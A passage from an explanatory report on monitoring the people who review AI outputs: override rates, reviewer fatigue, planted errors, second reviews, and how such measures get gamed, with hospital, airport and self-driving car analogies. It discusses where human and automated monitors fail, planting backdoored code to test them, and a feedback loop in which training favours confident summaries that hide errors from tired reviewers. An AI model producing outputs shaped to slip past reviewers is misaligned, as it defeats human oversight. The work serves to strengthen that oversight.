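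An organisation could separate habituation from other causes by introducing a new approval prompt to different teams in different months. If reviewers are growing used to the prompt, each team's override rate should fall after a similar amount of exposure, whereas if the AI has improved, every team's rate should fall on the date of the update.

### Months of working with AI

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this also applies to people who supervise AI agents. A developer who rarely writes code may gradually get worse at spotting mistakes in it.

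Colonoscopy offers some direct evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It compares examinations done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

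Skill loss is only one possible explanation. The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as how many the doctors find, so it has the same ambiguity as an override rate. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude a change in patients or workload. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect the AI's help, a habit that might be easier to reverse than skill loss. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested all of them without it, would give a clearer answer.

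The study also had no AI output to override, so it did not measure a catch rate. But what it measured is related, because when an AI fails to mark a growth, the doctor can find it only by searching unaided. In the letter-search experiment by Matzen and colleagues, the AI errors people were worst at noticing were targets it had failed to mark.

An override chart might show no sign of skill loss, or might even move in the reassuring direction. The reviewers in the earlier example catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 3% of correct outputs (d′ = 2.72). If their d′ drops to 2.2 while their threshold c stays the same, their catch rate falls to 72% and their false-override rate rises to 5.3%. With an AI error rate of 10%, the override rate increases from 10.7% to 11.9%, so a manager watching for a fall in overrides would think the reviewers had become more vigilant.

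An organisation could measure the skill more directly by regularly withholding the AI's answer on a random sample of cases and tracking how often the reviewer's own answer is right. This requires knowing the right answers and takes time the AI was meant to save, but it would also give reviewers practice.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

If review gets worse as cases accumulate, sending more cases to a person could let more errors through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this possibility in a simulation, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled them by hand, judging that 42 were safe to run automatically and 83 needed a person's approval or should have been blocked. A software guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, sent those at or above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer, and let the rest run.

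The simulated reviewer's catch rate depends only on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

h(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th review, and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. Escalating more actions leaves fewer dangerous ones to run unreviewed, but it also uses up the reviewer's attention sooner. Turan varied the guard's cut-off score to find the share of escalated actions that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

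| Reviewer capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions getting through at that share | Dangerous actions getting through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 35 at the best setting. These counts are weak evidence about real queues, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous and the test set was deliberately weighted towards hard cases.

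More importantly, Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and states that the result follows directly from this assumption. If the catch rate stayed constant, escalating another action could never let more errors through. The conclusion therefore depends on how steeply real reviewers' catch rates fall with fatigue.

The available field data suggest a much slower decline than in the simulation, at least for radiologists. The simulated reviewer's catch rate falls by two percentage points for each case past capacity, while the Norwegian radiologists' fell by 3.8 points over 190 cases, about a hundredth as fast. If a reviewer's catch rate fell that slowly, escalating all 125 actions would be safer than escalating 64% of them. Escalating 64% lets 45 actions run without review, and since only 42 of the 125 are safe, at least three of those 45 are dangerous. The reviewer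 would probably catch most of those three, and the extra work would cause less than one additional miss among the others.

Developers approving commands may tire much faster than radiologists, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break. Turan proposes studying real reviewers to replace the assumed fatigue curve with a measured one.

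## Can planted errors and second reviews show whether reviewers still catch mistakes?

An organisation can estimate the catch rate, which the log does not record, by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many its reviewers override. It can also have someone else re-examine a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted.

### Measuring the catch rate

If reviewers override 80 of 100 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 87%. This estimate doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong, but it assumes that reviewers treat planted errors like real ones.

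A blind second review instead estimates how many real errors got through. "Blind" means that the second reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided. Mixing some overridden outputs into the sample helps to keep it that way, since otherwise the second reviewer could infer that a colleague had accepted everything. Let m be the share of accepted outputs that the second reviewer finds wrong, and q the share of overrides that were right. With an override rate of r:

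errors getting through, as a share of all outputs = (1 − r)·m

h = r·q / [r·q + (1 − r)·m]

At the start of the earlier example, a team overrode 107 of 1,000 outputs, and 80 of those overrides were correct. Suppose a second reviewer examines 300 of the 893 accepted outputs and finds 7 wrong, or 2.3%. At that rate, about 21 of the 893 would be wrong, so the team would have caught about 80 of 101 errors, a catch rate of about 79%. The confidence interval is wide, from about 65% to 89%.

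Either method can separate a better AI from worse reviewers. In the earlier example, both led to an override rate of 4.5%, but the results of testing would differ greatly:

| | Better AI | Worse reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | about 40 | about 15 |
| Errors found in 300 accepted outputs | about 1 | about 22 |

An organisation that plants errors and also checks its overrides can work out the AI's error rate as e = r·q/h. This gives about 2% for the better AI and 10% for the AI with the worse reviewers.

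Second reviews become less efficient as the AI improves, because nearly all the outputs they cover are correct. To estimate a catch rate of 80% as precisely as 100 planted errors do, an organisation would need about 700 second reviews if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and about 3,800 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

### One dangerous command each

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people approving a coding agent's commands would stop a dangerous one. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

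Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6% (confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

With so many testers, chance is a minor concern. A bigger one is whether they behaved like ordinary users. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompt and might well catch more. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

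The result also leaves out the false-override rate, so it can't show how well testers distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of ordinary commands, as Claude Code users do, their d′ would be about 0.78. That is lower than the 1.13 of the experts in *EduPanel*, but it would mean the danger had some effect on their decisions. The 89% has the same limitation, since a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

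Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been more likely to reach 50 before the planted command appeared. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group. If the later group had 100 people, the confidence interval around its 5% would run from about 2% to 11%. Planting several errors per person at random positions would show whether the same people get worse.

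The low catch rate supported Anthropic's case for making the automated check the default, and Anthropic chose the test's commands, setting and measure. The evidence would be much stronger if an independent team repeated the test on developers' own projects.

People do much better when they expect threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught about two-thirds of them. Players knew spotting threats was the point of the game, so rarity probably explains only part of the difference. Some players caught threats by blocking almost everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

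Doctors who review AI-written messages may also miss most errors. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained planted errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with them adequately. This implies a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%, but the true rate could be quite different because the sample was small.

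### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have planted errors in this way for decades. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the image was inserted. If it was, the screener must re-examine the bag without it. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few of the inserted threats.

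In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1.2 million of these images, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat to about 2.9% of bags. To test whether the scores measured a lasting difference between screeners or mostly luck, the researchers split each screener's images randomly into two halves and correlated the scores from each half. This correlation, adjusted for the number of images, is the measure's reliability. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people.

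Screeners needed about 100 images each to reach 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that people missed more than a tenth of them. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average.

The standard formula for how reliability, R, changes with k times as many tests fitted the airport's data well:

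new reliability = k·R / [1 + (k − 1)·R]

If AI reviewers differ from one another about as much as the screeners did, testing each of them with 20 planted errors would produce scores with a reliability of only 0.32, meaning that about two-thirds of the variation in scores would be noise. A manager could use such scores to decide whose work to look at, but not to discipline anyone.

The scores also predicted performance on a more realistic test. The airport sent people through security with real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests, and screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the false images. This is good evidence that scores on planted errors reflect how well screeners detect real items, though the relationship is far from perfect. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues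 found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

Scores became less informative over time. As the average detection rate rose above 90%, screeners' scores bunched near the top, and by the last six months it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise images they had seen before. They recommend replacing the easiest images once the average detection rate approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a 2005 study, advises airports to use a large and representative library of images and to pool enough data before judging any screener.

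Planted images can reveal fatigue as well as differences between people. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, cites a study that used them to track how screeners' detection changed over time at work.

### How many planted errors does a chart need?

A CUSUM chart can be set to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. The chance of missing a planted error doubles from 20% to 40%, so a miss adds ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.693 to the score and a catch adds ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.288. Multiplied by seven and rounded, these become 5 points added for each miss and 2 subtracted for each catch. If the chart signals at 21 points, five misses in a row will trigger a signal.

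The Markov-chain method used for the earlier CUSUM gives the average number of planted errors before a signal. The table also shows how many reviews this takes if one case in every hundred is a planted error:

| Signals at | Planted errors to detect the fall | Reviews to detect it | Planted errors between false alarms | Reviews between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 13 | 1,300 | 68 | 6,800 |
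| 21 points | 21 | 2,100 | 220 | 22,000 |
| 28 points | 30 | 3,000 | 600 | 60,000 |

At this planting rate, the method works for teams. A team of ten that reviews 2,000 outputs a month would see 20 planted errors in that time, and the 21-point chart would detect the fall after about a month, with a false alarm roughly every 11 months. The method is too slow for individuals, because one reviewer handling 200 outputs a month would see only two planted errors, and detection would take almost a year.

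An ordinary chart of the override rate would sometimes be faster than the chart of planted errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the false-override rate stays at 3%, the same fall in the catch rate lowers the override rate from 10.7% to 8.7%. A CUSUM with a similar false-alarm rate would detect that in about 1,400 reviews, though it couldn't distinguish a change in the AI from a change in the reviewers. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the override rate falls from 4.5% to 4.1%, and detection takes about 6,000 reviews. The chart of planted errors still takes 2,100 reviews, because its speed doesn't depend on the AI's error rate.

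Some important review queues are too small for a planting rate of 1%. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of AI agents that companies use for their own research. The share that escapes both the automated monitors and the human reviewers would show how well the whole system works. The researchers are at Apollo Research, which has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way. They say nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

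Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Errors planted across all the agents' work would therefore hardly ever reach a person, and the result would mostly measure how well the monitors catch errors. To measure how well people catch them, Anthropic would have to plant errors among the transcripts people read. The 21-point chart would take about 43 weeks to detect a fall in the human catch rate from 80% to 60% if one in a hundred of those transcripts had a planted error, or about four weeks if one in ten did.

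### What can make planted errors misleading?

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 of an airport's false threat images. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out images of sparsely packed bags. Someone smuggling a real bomb would probably hide it among other things, so the airport's usual score overstates how well its screeners catch real threats.

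The mix of planted errors can distort the result in the same way. Players in the permission game missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that accessed credentials outside the task. An organisation that planted equal numbers of each would measure a catch rate of about 77%. If only a tenth of the real threats were obviously destructive and the rest accessed credentials, the true rate would be about 67%.

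The best source of realistic planted errors is probably the AI's own past mistakes. An organisation could collect the mistakes that second reviews uncover, plant similar ones in the same proportions, and report the catch rate separately for each type, since a steady 98% catch rate on easy errors could hide a sharp decline on subtle ones. Easy planted errors still have some use, because reviewers who start missing them are doing the job very badly.

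Reviewers may also recognise planted errors as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that about one in six false threats lay at an odd angle to the other objects in the scan. These were easier to spot, but without them the overall detection rate would have dropped only from about 88% to 87%, so screeners were evidently searching for weapons and not just for odd images. In an AI review queue, a sudden change in writing style or a command unrelated to the task might reveal the fake. Before using a planted error, an organisation could mix it with real mistakes and ask experienced reviewers to pick out the fake. It should also retire planted errors after a few uses and compare their catch rate with the estimate from second reviews. If the catch rate for planted errors rises while second reviewers find as many missed errors as before, reviewers have probably learned to spot the fakes.

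Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can make reviewers more alert. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, planting one error per hundred cases barely changes how often reviewers see errors. If it is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the same planting rate makes errors about eleven times as common.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested a large increase of this kind. Volunteers searched noisy images for a letter T, which stood for a tumour and appeared in 4% of the images. In one condition, two people examined each image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person examined each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that all contained a T, which raised the share of images with a T to 44%. Volunteers knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

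The planted images probably led people to find more of the real targets, but also to raise more false alarms. People became more willing to report a target, but there was only weak evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets. They also took 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5 to decide that an image contained no target. A second experiment, with blurred discs that looked more like tumours, had similar results. Only about 14 people did the main search in each experiment, so modest differences in skill could have gone unnoticed.

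This extra alertness is a problem for monitoring only if errors are planted irregularly. An organisation that planted errors during one audit week a year would measure only how well people review during that week. If it plants errors at a constant rate all year, reviewers work under the same conditions on real and planted cases, so the measured catch rate applies to their normal work. The extra alertness is then a benefit, although it may bring more false overrides and slower reviews. A change in the planting rate should count as a change to the queue, and the override and latency charts should then get a new baseline. The charts should also exclude planted cases.

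Feedback also affects catch rates. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people got feedback only during short bursts when targets were common. They kept expecting frequent targets after the bursts ended, and so missed fewer. Telling reviewers about planted errors straight away, as airports do, might have a similar effect. If an organisation starts giving such feedback halfway through the year, the catch rates before and after are not directly comparable.

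The most serious practical risk is that someone, or some software, acts on a planted error. A false dosage in a draft message could reach a patient, and a backdoored code change could end up in a product. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. A review system could similarly separate what the screen shows from what an approval does, and block every planted item whatever the reviewer decides. It should then show the reviewer that the error was planted and restore the original case for a proper review, as the airport software does when it shows the bag again. Otherwise the reviewer could miss a real error in the same case. Reviewers also need a rule to treat every suspicious output as real until the software identifies it as planted, so that they don't dismiss a real attack as another test.

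### Second reviewers with the same blind spots

Second reviews avoid most of these problems because they use the AI's real mistakes, but they take more work. A team that reviews 1,000 outputs a week would add about 7% to its workload by re-examining 300 a month. Planting one error per hundred outputs would add 1%, plus the work of writing the errors. The second reviewer should also have more time or expertise than the first, which adds to the expense.

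A second reviewer who is no better than the first will miss errors too, which makes the first reviewer's catch rate look too high. Suppose the reviewers who had started to skim catch 30 of 100 errors, and a colleague with the same habits re-examines everything they accepted. If the colleague finds 30% of the remaining 70, or 21 errors, the catch rate appears to be 30/51, or 59%, when it is really 30%. The estimate would be even higher if the colleague tended to overlook the same errors.

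Whether a second look helps depends on why the first reviewer missed the error. *Errors in visual search* reports experiments in which people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so another look would often find them. People were more likely to miss faint targets repeatedly. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which two searchers tended to miss the same rare targets. A second reviewer is therefore likely to catch a harmful command that a colleague approved in a hurry, but less likely to catch one that looks harmless to anyone with the same training.

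Anthropic's experiment makes it possible to measure such an overlap, because the number of dangerous commands is known. The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped 110. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 200 such experiments.

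An analyst who didn't know how many commands were dangerous might estimate the number by capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the automated check blocked. If they had refused the same share of all the dangerous commands, their 143 refusals would imply a total of 978. The testers and the check together stopped 943, so the analyst would conclude that 35 had got past both, when the real number was 110. An organisation can guard against this mistake by planting errors in the second reviewer's sample to measure how many that person misses.

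Using different kinds of reviewer also reduces the overlap in the errors they miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes, and contrasts it with the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment, who caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an organisation that uses one AI to re-check another's outputs should also have people examine part of the sample and ask them to look for what is missing.

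## How can the measures be gamed, and what limits the damage?

Careful reviewers might override 10% of an AI's outputs, but if an organisation orders its reviewers to override 10%, they will do so whether or not they are careful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a pattern in data tends to break down once someone relies on it to control people's behaviour. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart's analysis of why the British government failed to control inflation in the 1980s with money supply targets.

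Bevan and Hood studied how the English health service responded to targets. Some organisations volunteered their failures, and some did their best without hiding anything. Others shared the government's aims but manipulated the figures when they had a reason and an opportunity. A very few people falsified data to conceal serious wrongdoing. Reviewers of AI probably vary in the same way, and most of those who game the measures will only want to avoid trouble.

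### Token overrides and idle clocks

The team in the earlier example reviews 1,000 outputs a week, and its override rate dropped from 10.7% to 4.5% when it started to skim. If the manager demands the old rate back, the reviewers could read more carefully, but they can restore the rate more quickly by making a harmless change, such as moving a comma in a letter, to 62 correct outputs a week.

| | Careful | Skimming | Skimming, with token overrides |
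|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct outputs overridden, out of 900 | 27 | 15 | 77 |
| Override rate | 10.7% | 4.5% | 10.7% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 75% | two-thirds | 28% |
| Errors getting through | 20 | 70 | 70 |

A control chart would show a full recovery. If the reviewers picked outputs at random instead, four or five of the 62 would contain an error by chance. Moving a comma in those outputs would leave the errors in place, but anyone matching overrides to errors would count the edits as catches. An audit should therefore credit an override only if it deals with the error.

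Decision latency is just as easy to fake. If a manager flags approvals that take less than the minimum reading time, a reviewer can open an output, wait and then click. Reviewers who know the minimum will tend to click just after it, which leaves a spike in the data. The earlier example had a median of 20 seconds and a minimum of four. About 1.3% of decisions would normally take between four and five seconds, or two to three in a month of 200 decisions. If reviewers delayed 5% of their approvals until just after the minimum, there would be about 12. Reviewers who answer emails while they wait would not leave a spike.

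A manager whose team looks careless can also change what the team reviews. Suppose reviewers used to override 3% of routine commands and 21% of risky ones, and now override half as many of each. If 300 of every 1,000 commands are risky, their override rate has fallen from 8.4% to 4.2%. If the manager then adds a rule that automatically approves 609 of the 700 routine commands, the rate among the remaining 391 commands returns to 8.4%. Counting overrides per 1,000 commands proposed would still show a drop, from 84 to 33. The manager may have had a good reason for the rule, since it lets reviewers concentrate on risky commands. Redefining an override, for example to include every request for clarification, would also raise the rate but would be harder to justify.

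Companies that sell AI systems have the opposite incentive, because customers may take a low override rate as proof of accuracy. A vendor can lower the rate by making it tedious to reject the system's output, as the Polish job-centre software did by requiring counsellors to type a justification. Even a low rate that has not been manipulated is weak evidence of accuracy, because careless reviewers also override rarely.

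Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against using monitoring data to compare systems. The numbers depend on where and how much each company uses its system, and on which events it records. The company usually has the fullest data and an interest in the result, so outsiders need to see its definitions and methods.

### Four hours in the emergency department

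From 2001, the English government published star ratings for hospitals, and managers with poor results risked public embarrassment or dismissal. One target was that patients should spend no more than four hours in the emergency department. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the second quarter of 2004, even though more people were using emergency departments.

Independent evidence suggests that the official figures exaggerated the improvement. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the gap isn't an exact measure of gaming. But Bevan and Hood also cite British Medical Association surveys in which doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period that counted towards the rating.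 Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of admission to the department.

The recorded times showed signs of manipulation. CHKS, a company that compares hospitals' performance, found over 300 deaths recorded in the 239th minute after arrival and fewer than 25 in the 241st. Hospitals can't time deaths to meet a target as they can discharges, so staff probably recorded some of the times inaccurately. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

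The most serious harm occurred in work that no target covered. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. An organisation that monitors reviews of code changes but not of database commands could similarly push its reviewers to neglect the database commands.

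A target can achieve something even when people game it. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?* notes that studies have consistently found shorter waits after the target was introduced, although researchers disagree about whether patients' health improved. Inaccurate data aren't always a sign of dishonesty. When auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

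### Changing the expected number

Adjusting for case mix makes comparisons fairer, but people can manipulate the data used for the adjustment. A hospital's standardised mortality ratio is its number of deaths divided by the number a statistical model predicts, multiplied by 100. If the model predicts more deaths among palliative patients, a hospital can lower its ratio by recording more patients as palliative. Suppose it has 110 deaths and the model predicts 100, so its ratio is 110. If recording more patients as palliative raises the prediction to 115, the ratio falls to 96, although the same patients have died.

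*Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day* reports that the share of UK deaths recorded under palliative care rose sharply between 2006 and 2013, and attributes the rise to hospitals adjusting to the measure. That is plausible, but more patients may also have received palliative care, or staff may have recorded it more reliably.

Plotting the observed and expected counts separately makes this kind of change in the ratio easier to see. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) did this for an English hospital trust whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. For AI review, separate charts of observed and expected overrides would show whether a team's ratio had improved because the team overrode more or because someone had relabelled risky commands as routine, which lowers the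 expected number.

### An override count on California's roads

From 2014 until this year, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report how often a safety driver took over. These "disengagements" are overrides, counted per mile instead of per output, and companies with fewer of them looked better.

California's reporting rule covered takeovers after a technical failure and those where "safe operation" required the driver to take "immediate manual control". *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the state did not clearly define either phrase. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* describes one consequence. In November 2017, a traffic light turned red while a car operated by Cruise was on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco, and the safety driver took over to get it through the junction. Cruise left this out of its report on the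 grounds that safety hadn't required an immediate takeover. Nissan left out takeovers at the start and end of a drive, while Nvidia included them.

The choice of definition may have greatly affected how many disengagements Cruise reported. It reported six "qualifying" disengagements over nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco in November 2016. One unnamed person involved in its testing said that a single car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours. Even a much lower rate would be hard to reconcile with Cruise's count.

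Differences between roads also made comparisons harder. For 2017, Cruise reported about 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Waymo 0.18. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that California didn't record how many miles each company drove on each type of road. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles in the city and 0.1 on suburban roads. If the company moved from an even split to 90% suburban driving, the car's overall rate would fall from 0.55 to 0.19 without any change to the software.

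According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Cruise's technology chief, Kyle Vogt, argued that disengagement reports encouraged companies to test in easier places. He also said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy or caution. The criticism is sound, although Cruise had an interest in discrediting a comparison that favoured Waymo. Safety drivers may also hesitate to take over when they should if their company wants few disengagements.

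The reports also stopped when they might have mattered most. Companies no longer had to report disengagements or mileage to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once they moved from testing to commercial service (Chen and Shladover, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, 2024). The DMV cautioned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

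On 28 April 2026, the California DMV replaced disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that industry had pressed for a narrower measure. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the self-driving mode, including precautionary ones. That is far broader than Cruise's reading, so the regulator and the company apparently understood the rule differently.

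The new rules, summarised in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), require companies to report takeovers that respond to a system failure, driverless cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, and miles travelled. Companies must keep reporting these after they enter commercial service. During testing, they must also report hard braking, which means slowing by at least three metres per second while decelerating at more than five metres per second squared for half a second or longer.

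The braking measure leaves less room for interpretation than "safe operation" did, but it applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Most San Francisco streets have limits of 25 or lower, according to Chen and Shladover, so much of the hard braking there won't count. The new takeover count could also miss important cases, such as when a safety driver takes over because software that is working normally is about to misjudge a gap in traffic. Whether such a takeover counts will depend on how companies interpret "system failure".

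### When approvals train the AI

Training can shift an AI's outputs towards whatever reviewers approve, even if nobody intends to game the measures. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could create a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads fluently, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success. Training on such approvals favours plans that are confident, simplified and easy to skim. Reviewers find these harder to question, so they approve more of them.

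The earlier figures show how strong the pressure could be. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, whichever of two styles it uses to present its work. When it sets out the details and doubtful points, reviewers catch 80% of errors and approve 89.3% of outputs. When it gives a short, confident summary, they catch 30% of errors and approve 95.5% of outputs. Training that rewards approval would therefore favour the summaries. If reviewers' habits stayed the same, it would do so even if the summaries' error rate rose to nearly 32%.

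No study has yet demonstrated the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and support it with research on its parts. In one line of work, users preferred chatbots that took their side more often than other people would. In another, people favourably rated conversations with Claude that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. These findings show that users can approve of responses that aren't good for them, but not what happens when a developer repeatedly trains an agent on the approvals of tired reviewers.

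The loop would be hard to spot in override data, because the override rate would also fall after training if the AI had improved. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of oversight quality before relying on them for training. For example, a developer could reward only outputs that a second reviewer had confirmed. The developer should also keep some audit results out of training, because otherwise the AI would be trained to do well on the audit too.

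### Which defences work?

Pairing measures helps when faking one makes another look worse. Token overrides restored the skimming team's override rate, but they cut the share of correct overrides to 28%. That share also falls when an AI improves, so a fall alone doesn't prove gaming. A second review of 300 accepted outputs would show whether the team was still skimming, because it would find about 24 errors, compared with 7 when the team was careful. Token overrides are also unlikely to help a team pass a test with planted errors, because changing a comma elsewhere doesn't count as catching one.

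Adding more measures helps less. England's star ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, and hospitals still gamed the most important ones. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which implies that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent significant distortion if important parts of a job go unmeasured.

Random audits are probably the best defence for the effort they take. In the example, 58% of the team's overrides were tokens, so an auditor who read 20 at random would almost certainly find some. If only 10% were tokens, the auditor would find none about one time in eight. Bevan and Hood argue that the English system had an "audit hole" because nobody systematically checked the data behind the ratings. They recommend visits as well as statistics, and mention research on nursing homes in which inspectors got a useful tip from a member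 of staff on almost every visit. An auditor might learn more by asking a reviewer privately how the team meets its numbers than by studying another chart.

A stable, published definition of an override, with examples of borderline cases, would prevent disputes like the one over Cruise's car. If the definition has to change, the organisation can count overrides under both definitions for a few months to see how much of any jump comes from the new wording.

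Override quotas are worth avoiding entirely because they encourage token overrides and give careful reviewers a reason to stop early. A reviewer who would have overridden 12% of outputs might stop at a quota of 8%, especially if a higher figure would raise next year's quota. Soviet factory managers learned to exceed production targets only slightly for the same reason. This kind of gaming can be detected as underdispersion, meaning that reviewers' override rates vary less than chance would predict. If 20 reviewers with 400 cases each all had an underlying rate of 8%, chance would spread most of their results between about 5% and 11%. If all 20 reported between 7.5% and 8.5%, they would almost certainly be aiming for a number.

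Other job incentives can undermine these defences. A developer whose feature is due the next day, for example, will find it hard to reject the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues advise organisations to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to make sure that reviewers don't benefit personally when an output is approved.

One London hospital twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended operations itself, but staff are less likely to be so candid if the same information could get them fired. An organisation should therefore keep the data it uses to improve review separate from the data it uses to discipline people. The separation can't be absolute, because an employer has to act if a reviewer knowingly approves something harmful. The employer could then open a separate investigation that examines the cases and lets the reviewer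 respond, rather than relying on a chart made for another purpose.

### What staff should know

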